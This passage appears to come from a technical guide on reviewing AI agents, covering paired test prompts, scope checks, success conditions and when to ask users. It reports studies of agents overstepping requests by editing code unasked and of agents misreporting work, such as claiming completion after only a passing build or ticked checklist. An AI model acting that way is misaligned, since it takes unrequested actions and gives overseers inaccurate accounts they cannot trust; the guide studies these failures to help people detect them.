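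Hay's point about reasoning applies to several of these experiments. Jo's trials on Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking, and the distance sweeps left the models no room to reason. But reasoning doesn't remove the problem. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, scored only 57.8% on presence constraints in Li and colleagues' 500-prompt set, and 85% on the presence questions in CORE-100.

Danilevsky's claim that models have learned the question is only partly right. In one of Opper AI's later comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all recommended driving. In another, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 did so again, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 recommended walking. GPT-5.5 gave both answers to the same question, which shows that a single run can establish little. In a wider poll, Opper AI's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 models recommended walking and 12 recommended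 driving.

One of the replies in the split comparison supports her point about intent. It said the user would obviously have to drive if the car itself needed to be there, but recommended walking on the assumption that they were going to buy a wash or use the equipment. That reading is possible but unlikely, given that the user had just said they wanted to wash their car.

Models fail on questions that never went viral, which is the stronger reason for concern. When Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 answers in July 2026, several widely used models still missed presence constraints in newly written questions. A developer checking a product for this weakness will learn more from new pairs than from asking about the car wash again.

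### How to build a pair

Suppose a user has a hardback library book due today and asks whether to spend a minute on the library's website or forty minutes on the bus to the library.

1. **Find the fact that should decide the answer.** If the user needs to return the book, it has to reach the library, so they should take the bus. Write the request without spelling this out.
2. **Include a detail that favours the wrong answer.** Here it is the time saved by using the website.
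3. **Change as little as possible so that the right answer reverses.** Replacing "return" with "renew" is enough, because the user can renew the book online. Li and colleagues allowed a difference of at most two words in length, so that a change in the answer would be hard to blame on anything else.
4. **Check both versions with people.** Show each person only one version, and drop the pair if they disagree about the answer. Li and colleagues rejected a question about replacing a watch battery because many jewellery shops do offer the service.
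5. **Run both versions in the real product.** Use its full set of instructions, since a prompt that works alone may fail there. Start a new conversation each time, run each version at least ten times, and vary the order of the options.
6. **Mark each version by its own correct answer.** This matters especially if another model does the marking. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the Active constraint while it marked Removed answers, it rejected 95 of the 96 correct ones.
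7. **Calculate the scores.** Suppose the model recommends the bus in nine of ten runs for "return" and three of ten for "renew". Then p_A is 0.9, p_R is 0.3, selectivity is 0.6 and balanced accuracy is 0.8. The model usually notices that the book has to travel, but sometimes sends people on a needless bus ride.
8. **Repeat with pairs on other subjects.** A model may do well on library books and badly on tyres. To test a new prompt, run every pair with and without it, and check that p_A hasn't risen only because the model now gives the cautious answer everywhere.

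The method also works for agents, where the reviewer compares actions instead of answers. For the slow invoice export, the reviewer could ask the agent to find out why the export is slow in one request and to fix it in the other. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the project so that earlier edits don't carry over. If the agent edits the code in nine of ten runs for each request, asking for a diagnosis instead of a repair had no visible effect on whether it made changes.

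## Checking the scope of the work

An agent that edits code when the user only asked for a diagnosis has gone beyond the scope of the request. Work can also leave out something the request covered, or cover the wrong object or period, such as last year's sales instead of this year's. A reviewer can look for different signs of each mistake.

### When a question becomes an edit

In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents overreached in two ways. They treated a question as permission to change code, or a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or redesign part of the system.

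One developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed that landscape was a mistake and changed the whole presentation to 4:3, which it wrongly described as portrait. The developer replied that they wanted every slide in 16:9 landscape, so slide 2 may have been the only one that looked right to them. The agent did suggest a cause, but it also left the developer with an edit to undo.

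Misread intent accompanied 39.29% of overreach episodes, and the two problems appeared in the same session 1.39 times as often as they would by chance, the strongest link between any two symptoms. This suggests that agents sometimes do too much because they believe the user wants it, in which case a clearer request might stop them. In the other 60% or so, where no misreading was labelled, the agents may have understood the task and kept working after finishing it. Limiting what they could change would probably help those agents more than explaining the goal better. We can't tell from the labels whether this is so, because Tang and colleagues give "scope overreach" as the cause of 66.99% of overreach episodes, which does little more than restate the symptom.

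In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measured how often agents respond to questions by making edits. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue each one in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions for up to three exchanges. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When the simulated user asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek answered, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another session, Kimi wrote in its reasoning that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution", then edited the file.

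These counts include harmless edits. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, all involving changes to comments or documentation. Excluding such edits would leave about 55% of the flagged sessions, though ten checks are too few for a precise estimate.

To check whether work went beyond the request, a reviewer can look for changes that the request neither asked for nor made necessary. If the user only asked questions, any edit is usually such a change.

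### When a small task grows

Another developer in Tang and colleagues' data wanted a minimal SQL change to let one database column hold empty values, but the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues classify this as a broken rule rather than overreach because the developer had explicitly asked for a narrow change. The distinction affects the remedy. The developer with the slides could have added "don't change anything yet", but this developer had already stated the limit, and repeating it might not have worked. A safer remedy would be to make the agent get approval before it edits additional files.

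Stating the limit is still worthwhile. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. It took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of the scenarios without the statement and in none of the matching scenarios with it. Qu and colleagues argue that the agent was responding to the text of the statement instead of working out the boundaries itself. A test that spells out the scope can therefore make an agent look more careful than it will be with ordinary requests.

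Extra work can start with a sensible concern. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task to add one option to the part of an astronomy library that writes tables. An agent working alone wrote a 24-line solution that passed the hidden tests. In another version, the agent consulted a reviewer and a critic, which were also language models. The reviewer asked what would happen if someone called the read function separately. The agent then added a new read function and removed an existing setting. The task required neither change, and the resulting 32-line solution failed.

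That solution was only eight lines longer than the successful one, and length is generally a poor guide to overreach. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined thousands of successful solutions by coding agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers did. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and another 13% were documentation, both of which a reviewer might well welcome.

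To find unnecessary code, Goel and colleagues removed each block of changes in turn and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's solution were unneeded by this measure, compared with nearly 14% in a developer's. Both figures probably include useful code, because the tests don't check everything a program should do. Under a stronger check, developers had a smaller share of unneeded code than agents. Of the agents' unneeded blocks, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by making it raise an error on some inputs. These blocks deserve more of a reviewer's attention than extra tests do, even if the tests run to a hundred lines.

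### When part of the job is missing

In an invented example, a hotel asks an agent to remove the fax number from its winter booking form. The agent deletes the field, and the page looks right. But the server still rejects any booking without a fax number, so guests can no longer book a room. The agent needed to change that rule too, even if the hotel didn't know it existed.

Here the reviewer should look for anything that still depends on the old version. For a question, the equivalent check is to list everything the user asked about and find each item in the answer. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, give an example in which a user asks how two changes to advertising would affect both overall views and sales. The resulting chart shows only the effect on sales, with nothing to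 indicate that half the answer is missing. (An agent can also repair one instance of a fault and miss the general rule, which a later section covers.)

### When the work applies to the wrong thing

Tang and colleagues found agents that published the wrong page to a live website or saved work to the wrong branch (a separate line of development within a project). The work may be good in such cases, so checking its quality won't reveal the mistake.

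Data analysis tools can also get the scope wrong. In one of Gathani and colleagues' examples, the question is about transactional emails, such as receipts, but the tool calculates open rates for every email in the dataset. In another, a tool compares different weeks from the ones the user specified.

Names, dates or totals that don't match the request are signs that the work has the wrong scope. If a company sent 3,000 receipts last month and a chart of those receipts covers 50,000 emails, the chart includes other kinds of email. A reviewer should check these details even when the chart's title is correct, because the data may still be wrong.

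### A reachable target that looked impossible

Gathani and colleagues studied what-if analysis, in which people change assumptions and see the predicted effect on a result such as sales. They had GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each turn 150 business questions directly into interactive tools. Depending on the model, 17.3% to 44.7% of the attempts produced no working tool, and 35.5% to 81.9% of the working tools contained at least one mismatch with the intended analysis.

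The objective and the constraints were among the weakest parts. "Objective" here means only whether to maximise a quantity, minimise it or reach a target. The worst model on each measure got the objective wrong in 77.5% of the questions that had one, and the constraints wrong in 58.2%. A language model did the scoring and agreed with people on 90% of 40 samples, but agreement was lowest on the objective.

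The answer key also involves some judgment. Two people wrote the intended analysis for each question in the full set of 405 and initially disagreed on 44.2%, though they settled nearly all of these disagreements by discussion. Some of the models' mismatches with the key may therefore reflect reasonable readings of ambiguous questions.

In one of the clearest failures, a company wanted sales above $950,000. GPT-5 had to work out how much paid views and Google impressions (the number of times an advert appears) would need to rise, "under conditions of less than 15,000" affiliate impressions per week in Division B. It produced a tool with sliders, summary cards and a coloured chart of predicted sales. The highest prediction was $933,027, and GPT-5 reported that the company couldn't reach the target.

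The code contained two mistakes, only the first of which was a scope error. It applied the 15,000 limit when calculating the starting values but trained the prediction model on all of Division B, including the weeks the limit should have excluded. It also tried only a coarse set of possible increases, which barely changed the predicted sales. When Gathani and colleagues corrected both mistakes and reran the analysis, the prediction reached $1,253,612.

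That figure is a prediction from past data, so the company might not sell that much. But a manager who saw the first tool might have abandoned a plan that the data supported. The screen displayed the 15,000 limit, so the manager would have had to read the code to discover that the predictions didn't use it.

### Writing down the analysis before building it

Gathani and colleagues propose that the model first write a short specification, which the user can inspect before any code for the tool exists. A fixed program then turns the specification into the tool, so the language model doesn't get a second chance to change its meaning. For the sales question, the specification would need six pieces of information:

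| Part | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Scope | Division B, in weeks with fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions |
| Outcome | Sales |
| What changes | Paid views and Google impressions |
| Constraints | Any limits that the recommended plan must respect |
| Objective | Reach more than $950,000 |
| Type of analysis | Work backwards from a target |

The table shows that the question is ambiguous. The 15,000 figure could restrict either which past weeks the model learns from (scope) or what the company may do in future (a constraint). Gathani and colleagues treat it as scope when they explain GPT-5's mistake, but as a constraint when they discuss a faulty specification. A manager who saw the table could say which they meant, or that they meant both.

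Writing specifications didn't make the models much better at understanding questions. Three models wrote 1,215 specifications, of which only 52.42% were correct at first and 80.42% were correct after repair. Repair relied on people to identify the type of error in each faulty specification, and the model then received instructions and examples for fixing it. When models had to judge whether a specification contained an error, they were right only 64.06% of the time. Some repairs also introduced new errors, because the model changed parts of the specification that it should have left alone.

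The experiment shows that people who know the format can find misreadings and correct them before they end up in code. Gathani and colleagues didn't test the method with end users, so we don't know whether a busy manager could do the same. A plain-language version of the six parts might be easier for managers to check, but that would need testing.

### When a limit becomes a preference

Mathematical optimisation has a similar problem. A user describes a decision, such as how many trucks to send, and a language model translates the description into equations and code to find the best answer. The translation must specify which quantity to optimise, whether to maximise or minimise it, and which limits every solution must stay within.

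*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes translations that reverse the direction of the objective or weaken "exactly two" to "at most two". Experts labelled 6,292 translations by thirteen models. For some models, up to 31.1% of the translations that reached the correct optimal value had the wrong structure. For instance, a missing limit does not change the optimal value when the best solution stays within that limit anyway.

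Only 92 of the translations had errors in the objective, compared with 571 in the constraints. In the what-if tools, by contrast, the objective was one of the weakest parts. The optimisation problems may have been clearer about what to maximise or minimise.

Treating a limit as a preference, and a preference as a limit, can change an assistant's answer. In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to send brochures to a trade fair and says, "They have to arrive by Thursday. Try to keep it under $150."

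| Service | Arrival | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | Wednesday | $240 |
| Express | Thursday | $180 |
| Standard | Friday | $120 |
| Economy | Monday | $70 |

Thursday is the limit and $150 is the preference. Only overnight and express arrive in time, and express is closer to the preferred price, so the assistant should book express and mention that it costs $30 more than the user hoped. If the assistant treats $150 as the limit and Thursday as the preference, it will rule out both and choose standard, which arrives a day late.

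Suppose express costs $140. It meets both conditions, so the assistant would book it under either reading, and a reviewer who checked only the booking would miss the mistake. The reviewer could find the mistake by asking the assistant to list its limits and preferences separately, or by repeating the request with prices that make a limit and a preference conflict.

Li, Guo and colleagues built a detector that first separates hard requirements from soft preferences, then sends the translation to language models that specialise in objectives, variables, constraints or code. It raised no false alarm on 85.3% of 484 correct translations, compared with 48.3% for a single model doing the whole check. When the researchers planted one error, the detector's first diagnosis matched the exact error type only 40.3% of the time. The detector could help a reviewer decide where to look, but it misses too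 much to replace the reviewer.

### How to compare the request with the changes

A scope check needs three lists: what the user asked for, what changed, and what stayed the same.

1. **List what the request covers.** Include the objects, dates, limits and exclusions, and write the list before looking at the result, which might otherwise influence it.
2. **Get the changes from a record.** Use a comparison of the files, a log of sent messages or the history of a document. The agent's own summary may leave something out.
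3. **Explain every change.** The request should either ask for it or make it necessary. Look first at unexplained changes that affect how something behaves.
4. **Find every requested item in the result.** If the user asked for two figures, check that there are two.
5. **Check what stayed the same.** Look for nearby things that depend on the change, as well as things the user wanted to protect.
6. **Compare names, dates and totals.** Check them in the underlying data or the live product, as well as in headings.

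The agent can help with the third step, but the reviewer shouldn't rely on it. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to review their own changes on SWE-bench Verified, the agents found only about 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed.

For the hotel's request to remove the fax number from the winter booking form, the completed check might look like this:

| Item | Did the request require a change? | What happened | Finding |
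|---|---|---|---|
| Fax field on the winter form | Yes | Removed | Correct |
| Server rule that requires a fax number | Yes, for bookings to work | Unchanged | Too narrow |
| Layout of the payment page | No | Redesigned | Too wide |
| Summer booking form | No | Unchanged | Correct |

If the agent had instead removed the field from the summer form and left the winter form alone, the check would show one missing change and one unrequested change of the same kind. That combination usually means the agent made the right change in the wrong place.

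## Checking whether the model invented its own definition of done

When the hotel's agent deleted the fax field, the booking page looked right, but guests still couldn't book a room. If the agent had then reported, "The winter form now works without a fax number," it would have claimed more than it knew, because it knew only that the field was gone. It would have had to submit a booking to know that the form worked.

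An invented definition of done is a success condition that the model substitutes for the one the user or the project set. The real condition is often unstated, or takes effort to check, for example by making a test booking. The model instead checks a related condition that is easier to verify, such as whether the field is gone, the program builds without errors, a stage of the plan has ended, or every item on a list is ticked. When that condition holds, the model reports that the real one has been met.

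The easier condition is usually some evidence for the real one, which makes the swap hard to notice. For example, a program has to build before it can work, but a successful build doesn't guarantee that it works.

An agent can also stop too early without claiming anything false. If the agent had reported, "I've removed the field but haven't tried a booking," the hotel would have known what was left to check. A reviewer therefore has to check separately whether the agent stopped at the right point and whether its report matches what it had established.

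### Claims that went further than the work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared what agents reported with records of what the agents had done. They started from Tang and colleagues' 1,221 annotations of agents misreporting their work and traced them to the original SWE-chat sessions. They kept only cases in which the user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

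This gave the researchers 395 claims. For 56 of these, they couldn't tell from the records what state the work had been in, so they sorted the other 339 into four categories with eleven subtypes. Two of the researchers coded the claims independently, with an average kappa of 0.757 across the subtypes.

| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Overstated success** | 235 | 69.3% |
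| Part of the work was missing or still faulty | 110 | 32.4% |
| The promised behaviour failed under some condition | 71 | 20.9% |
| An intermediate result served as proof that the product worked | 56 | 16.5% |
| **Misreported observation**, such as a count or a check result | 45 | 13.3% |
| **Faulty technical explanation** | 42 | 12.4% |
| **Work or evidence credited to the wrong source, place or version** | 28 | 8.3% |

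(The numbers overlap slightly because a claim can have more than one label.)

The 56 claims about intermediate results are the closest match to a model inventing its own definition of done. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that would use it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it right away.

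In one example of overstated completeness, the largest subtype, an agent was asked to add a dropdown list for choosing a domain. It changed a form and the server code, ran a build that passed, and reported, "All changes are in place." But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries inline, and these still used text boxes. The build couldn't catch this because text boxes are valid code. To check whether the task was done, the agent would have had to find every control on the page that takes a domain and try it.

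In another case, the work was apparently fine but went to the wrong place. A user wanted changes in a particular pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch of a project into another. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported, "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name before it discovered that it was using the wrong repository. It then pushed to the right one and confirmed that the pull request contained the change and could be merged, a check it should have made before reporting that it was done.

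### Passing tests and work worth merging

The 225 tests couldn't have caught the mistake because they didn't check the code's destination. Tests can also miss faults in the code itself. Another task required a database to have the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete. But its code stopped early whenever a table already had a certain kind of key, so those tables could still lack the required indexes.

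A maintainer deciding whether to merge this work would need to know that it handles all three kinds of table and is in the pull request. They may also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which tests rarely measure. Passing tests is therefore a poor definition of done, even though most merges require it.

### How common these claims are

Yang and colleagues' 339 claims come only from cases where a user noticed a problem and the agent admitted it, so they can't show how often agents make false reports. To estimate that, the researchers randomly sampled 500 other SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where they could. Excluding unsuitable and unresolved cases left 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the record before it, and another verified the result.

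The researchers found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The 37.24% includes mistakes like a wrong file count, so the share with an invented definition of done is probably lower. The 37.24% could also understate misreporting, because the researchers left some claims unresolved. They present the figure as a description of these reports, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

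When users objected to a false claim, dealing with the problem took a median of three user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. Some of that time went on finishing or repairing the work, which the user would have needed anyway.

In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, misreporting made up a growing share of visible failures between February 2025 and April 2026. As with misread intent, the mix of editor and command-line sessions makes the trend harder to interpret. The share rose in both settings, but neither rise was statistically significant.

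### "10/10 tasks" and a missing column

Stating the condition clearly doesn't always prevent the problem. One developer in Tang and colleagues' data asked an agent to recheck task 211 item by item and confirm that the feature was functionally complete. The agent said it had reviewed the documentation checklist and the relevant code, and run checks. It concluded that "10/10 tasks are in place and the functional chain is complete." The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column called "extra_ips".

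Using the feature once would have been a better test than ticking ten items off a list. Adding an extra IP address to the developer's database would have revealed the fault immediately. It's less clear why the agent got this wrong. Perhaps nobody had written the code to create the column, or perhaps the code existed but nobody had applied it to the developer's database. In the second case, the agent's checks may have passed on a different copy of the database.

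The cause label for this episode is "Cannot Determine", as are 48.17% of the cause labels for misreporting. The developer explicitly asked about function, and the agent's answer was also about function, so the agent misunderstanding the request isn't the most natural explanation.

### Stopping when a stage ends

A research agent provides a much simpler example of stopping early. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and agent software. Each agent had to work through six stages without human help, from forming an idea to reviewing its own finished report.

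In one run, the model qwen3.7-max stopped after about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis and described what would disprove it. It then wrote that it was stopping, had completed the first stage, and was ready for the next instruction. It had written no code and run no experiment, so it scored zero.

Everything in that message was true. The agent had completed the first stage, but it treated the end of the stage as a point to hand control back to a user who wasn't there. In another run, the same model started a set of forecasts in the background and asked what the user would like to focus on next. The system then shut down the unfinished job. Fei and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent mistaking an automated run for a chat. They classify the 65-second run as giving up early, but the same mistake would explain it at least as well.

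Such stops seem rare. Early stopping and two other failures to change course together made up only about 3% of failures recorded in the 800 runs. Fei and colleagues can't rule out that the runs' fixed limits on time and tokens encouraged some agents to finish early, though that seems an unlikely reason to stop after a minute.

Far more often, agents completed the review stage without acting on the review. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered it anyway. One agent compared a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling loads with a neural network. In its review, the agent concluded that the network was almost certainly broken and that the main finding was therefore "uninterpretable". It still opened the abstract by claiming that the simple model had outperformed the network by 22.4%. Another agent left the placeholder text "To be filled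 in Stage F" in the review fields, even in Stage F, which was the review stage.

These agents seem to have counted the review as done once the text existed or the run ended, even though the review was meant to improve the report. A judging agent assigned the labels, and Fei and colleagues treat this group of failures as less certain than the others. The 82.5% therefore suggests a widespread problem rather than an exact rate.

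### Reaching a goal without recognising it

An agent can also finish the work without recognising that it has. In software this is hard to measure, because people may disagree about whether the work is complete. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated house, where a program can check the state of every object.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks, such as turning on a lamp. The models saw only images from a first-person camera and received no confirmation that an action had worked. They had to end each task by reporting its state. The researchers scored whether the model had reached the goal, then whether it had both reached the goal and reported it correctly.

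| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached almost the same number of goals, but their final success rates were 19.7 percentage points apart. Doubao correctly reported about 92% of the goals it reached, compared with about 44% for InternVL. InternVL's typical failure was to keep acting until it ran out of steps, without ever reporting, whereas GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more typically declared success too soon.

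The difference between the two columns doesn't show whether a model claimed success prematurely. A model that reported success every time would get full credit for the manipulation tasks it completed, even though it made a false claim about every one it failed. Anyone using this kind of score should also count false reports.

Chen and colleagues also tried telling the models whether each action had worked. This generally helped the models reach more goals, but it improved reports only for models that already reported their achievements accurately. Better execution may therefore do little for an agent that is bad at judging its own progress. The tasks had clearly stated goals, so most of these failures are probably errors of judgement rather than misreadings of the request.

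### How Anthropic dealt with early finishes

In an undated engineering post on building whole applications with Claude, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work prematurely as it approached what it believed was the limit on how much text it could handle at once. Summarising the conversation to shorten it didn't solve this, so Anthropic had to start a new agent with an empty history and a written handover.

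The problem depended heavily on the model. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour was gone when the company used the same setup with Claude Opus 4.5, and the resets had become "dead weight". The post on building applications describes the behaviour only as largely removed. A team that added resets for Sonnet 4.5 and kept them with Opus 4.5 would have had a more complex system with little benefit.

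Agents also praised their own work, even when a person could see it was mediocre. This persisted after the change of model. Working alone, Opus 4.5 built a retro video game maker that looked plausible at first, but the characters in its games appeared on screen and didn't respond to the controls.

Anthropic combined three remedies:

- **A feature list fixed in advance.** An earlier setup had used one agent to divide a specification into a list of tasks and another to build one feature at a time. In the newer setup, a planning agent first expanded a short request into a full specification.
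- **End-to-end checks.** An evaluating agent clicked through the running application as a user would, and also tested the database and the server.
- **A separate evaluator.** Before each block of work, the building agent and the evaluator agreed what "done" would mean and how to test it. One block had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. If the work fell short on any of the main grading criteria, it went back to the builder.

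With this setup, Opus 4.5 produced a game maker whose games were playable, although one level trapped the player behind a wall. The run cost more than 20 times as much as the one with the agent working alone. The comparison rests on two runs judged by the engineer who designed the setup, so it is better evidence of what the method can do than of how much it usually helps.

The engineer also had to read the evaluator's logs and revise its instructions several times, because in early runs Claude found real faults, rationalised them as unimportant, and approved the application. With Opus 4.6, he could stop dividing the work into blocks and run the evaluator once at the end. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still helped with harder ones.

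Models that agree among themselves on what "done" means may also settle on something the user didn't want. The original request named a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviours for the characters and a playable test mode. The planner, which had instructions to be ambitious, turned this into 16 features, including music and links for sharing games. That suited the experiment, but if a user had wanted a small tool, the evaluator would still have enforced the planner's longer list. The user should approve the list before the agents start to build.

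### Checking the report as well as the product

An evaluator that uses the product can miss false statements about where the work is or which version is running. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to catch these. It uses GPT-6 Astra to divide a report into claims, compare each with the record of the work, and give its evidence. The researchers instruct the model to look for the kinds of mistake they categorised, such as a result from the wrong version or a claim that covers more than the agent tested.

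They compared it with GPT-6 Astra given the same material and only the question, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Combined score for faithful and unfaithful claims (macro-F1) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

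In one report, an agent claimed to have built infinite scroll, but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but the simple question didn't. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, although that command normally creates it.

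A long, structured check found more than a short question did, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the categories themselves. The detector and the researchers' labels may also share some errors. Because the detector works from the record, it can't discover a fault that nobody has looked for. If no one has tried to make a booking without a fax number, the detector can flag that the agent never tested this, but someone has to try such a booking to find out whether it works.

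### When a false claim is a misreading

Yang and colleagues' categories describe how a claim differs from the record, not what the agent believed the user wanted, so the 235 overstated claims shouldn't all be counted as misreadings of the user's goal.

If the easier condition appears in the agent's plan, before it knows how the work will turn out, the agent most likely misread the goal. If the hotel's agent had written at the start, "Goal: remove the fax field from the page," and then done exactly that, it would have misread the success condition. If it had instead written, "Goal: let guests book without a fax number," and checked only the page, it would probably have understood the request but checked its work badly.

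The order of events can also point to gaming. If the agent tried a booking, saw it fail, and only then began to describe removing the field as the goal, it is unlikely to have misunderstood the task.

In the dropdown case, the agent may have thought the task covered only the form, or it may not have known about the inline controls. A record of the files it opened could help show which. If it read the code for the inline controls and still left them out of its plan, it probably interpreted the task too narrowly. If it never opened that code, either explanation is still possible. In the pull request case, the agent probably had the right destination in mind but made a simple mistake about how to reach it.

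Often the log contains no plan, or only a final message such as "Done." The reviewer can then establish that the claim of completion was false or unsupported, but should treat the cause as unknown. Any explanation the agent gives after a complaint is weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier about asking a model what the user wanted.

### How to write and check success conditions

1. **Describe what someone will be able to do.** "A guest can book a winter room without a fax number" is a better condition than "remove the fax field", because the agent can't meet it by changing only the page.
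2. **Name the place, version and circumstances.** For code, this might be a particular pull request. For a database feature, it might be the database the customer uses.
3. **Find the easier condition the agent might settle for.** Then choose a check that would fail if only that condition held.
4. **Agree on the list before work starts.** The agent can suggest conditions, but the user should approve them. During the work, the agent may mark an item as met but shouldn't delete or reword it without asking.
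5. **State when the agent may stop.** If nobody will be available to reply, tell it to continue through every stage. If it can't run a check, it should report that item as unchecked.
6. **Give the checks to someone else.** A person or a separate agent should use the finished product, especially when the task is difficult for the model. The evaluator needs the original request as well as the agreed list, so that it can spot anything the list left out.
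7. **Compare the report with the record.** Start with the claims that will decide whether to merge, publish or pay for the work. Check that the evidence concerns the right object and version, and that it covers the circumstances the claim mentions.

For the hotel, the list might look like this:

| Success condition | Easier condition | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A guest can book a winter room without a fax number | The field is no longer on the page | Submit a test booking and find it in the reservation system |
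| Staff can still open older bookings that include a fax number | The project's tests pass | Open one of those bookings |
| The change is on the public website | The agent has pushed the code | Load the public form and confirm which version it runs |

If the agent can't access the public website, it should mark the third item as unchecked in its report and name the version it pushed. Reviewers should treat that as a good report. If they penalise it for being incomplete, the people who write the agent's instructions will have a reason to ask for more confident reports.

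## Deciding when to ask the user

A user who approves a list of success conditions before work starts can catch a misreading early, but the approval takes time. If an agent asked about every uncertainty, using it would soon take longer than doing the job by hand, so it needs a way to decide which ones are worth asking about.

### A rule for asking or proceeding

An agent should ask when the chance that it has misread the request, multiplied by the cost of acting on the misreading, exceeds the cost of the question. If p is the chance of a wrong reading, C is the cost of acting on it and q is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

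p × C > q

The rule assumes that the user's answer makes clear what they meant. Asking then always incurs a loss of q. Proceeding incurs a loss of C if the reading is wrong and none if it is right, so the expected loss is p × C.

In an invented example, a charity asks an agent to write personal letters to "last year's donors". The agent would use the calendar year, but there's a 30% chance that the charity means its financial year, and redoing the letters would take 60 minutes. The charity also asks for a bar chart of donations. There's a 5% chance that it wants the bars in a different order, which would take 10 minutes to fix. Asking the charity about either the year or the order would take 5 minutes.

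| | Donor letters | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong reading | 30% | 5% |
| Time lost if the reading is wrong | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average loss from proceeding | 18 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Cost of the question | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Better choice | Ask | Proceed |

The agent needs only a rough estimate of p. Asking about the letters is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 5/60, or about 8%, so a guess of 15% or 50% leads to the same decision. Asking about the chart is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%.

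A wrong guess can also cost money or cause harm. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. Even a small chance of that would justify a question. Asking can also cause a long delay, for example if the user is asleep and the work has to wait until morning.

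The main difficulty is that an agent can't estimate the chance of a misreading if it hasn't noticed that another reading exists.

### Ambig-SWE: can agents tell when something is missing?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested three abilities: noticing that a request is incomplete, asking questions that obtain the missing details, and using the answers to finish the task. They started with the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had judged complete enough to solve. They had GPT-4o summarise each issue so that a coding agent would understand the general problem but lack the details to solve it. The summaries left out more code snippets and error messages than the vague reports people naturally write, so they are a severe form of underspecification.

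Six models worked on the issues in three settings: with the full issue, with the summary alone, and with the summary and access to a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user and was given the full issue and the names of the files that needed changes. In the third setting, the instructions required the models to ask questions, because most asked none otherwise.

All six models solved significantly more issues when they could question the user than when they had only the summary, but significantly fewer than when they had the full issue. The largest relative gain over the summary-only setting was 74%, which would be the gain for a model that went from solving 20% of issues to 34.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to its full-issue performance, reaching 89% of it, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

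These gains show how much the answers help, but not whether an agent would choose to ask for them. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either the full issue or the summary at random and let it decide. They tried three prompts with increasing encouragement to ask. The results for the strongest were:

| Model | Asked about a full issue | Didn't ask about a summary | Overall accuracy |
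|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 18% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36% | 10% | 76% |
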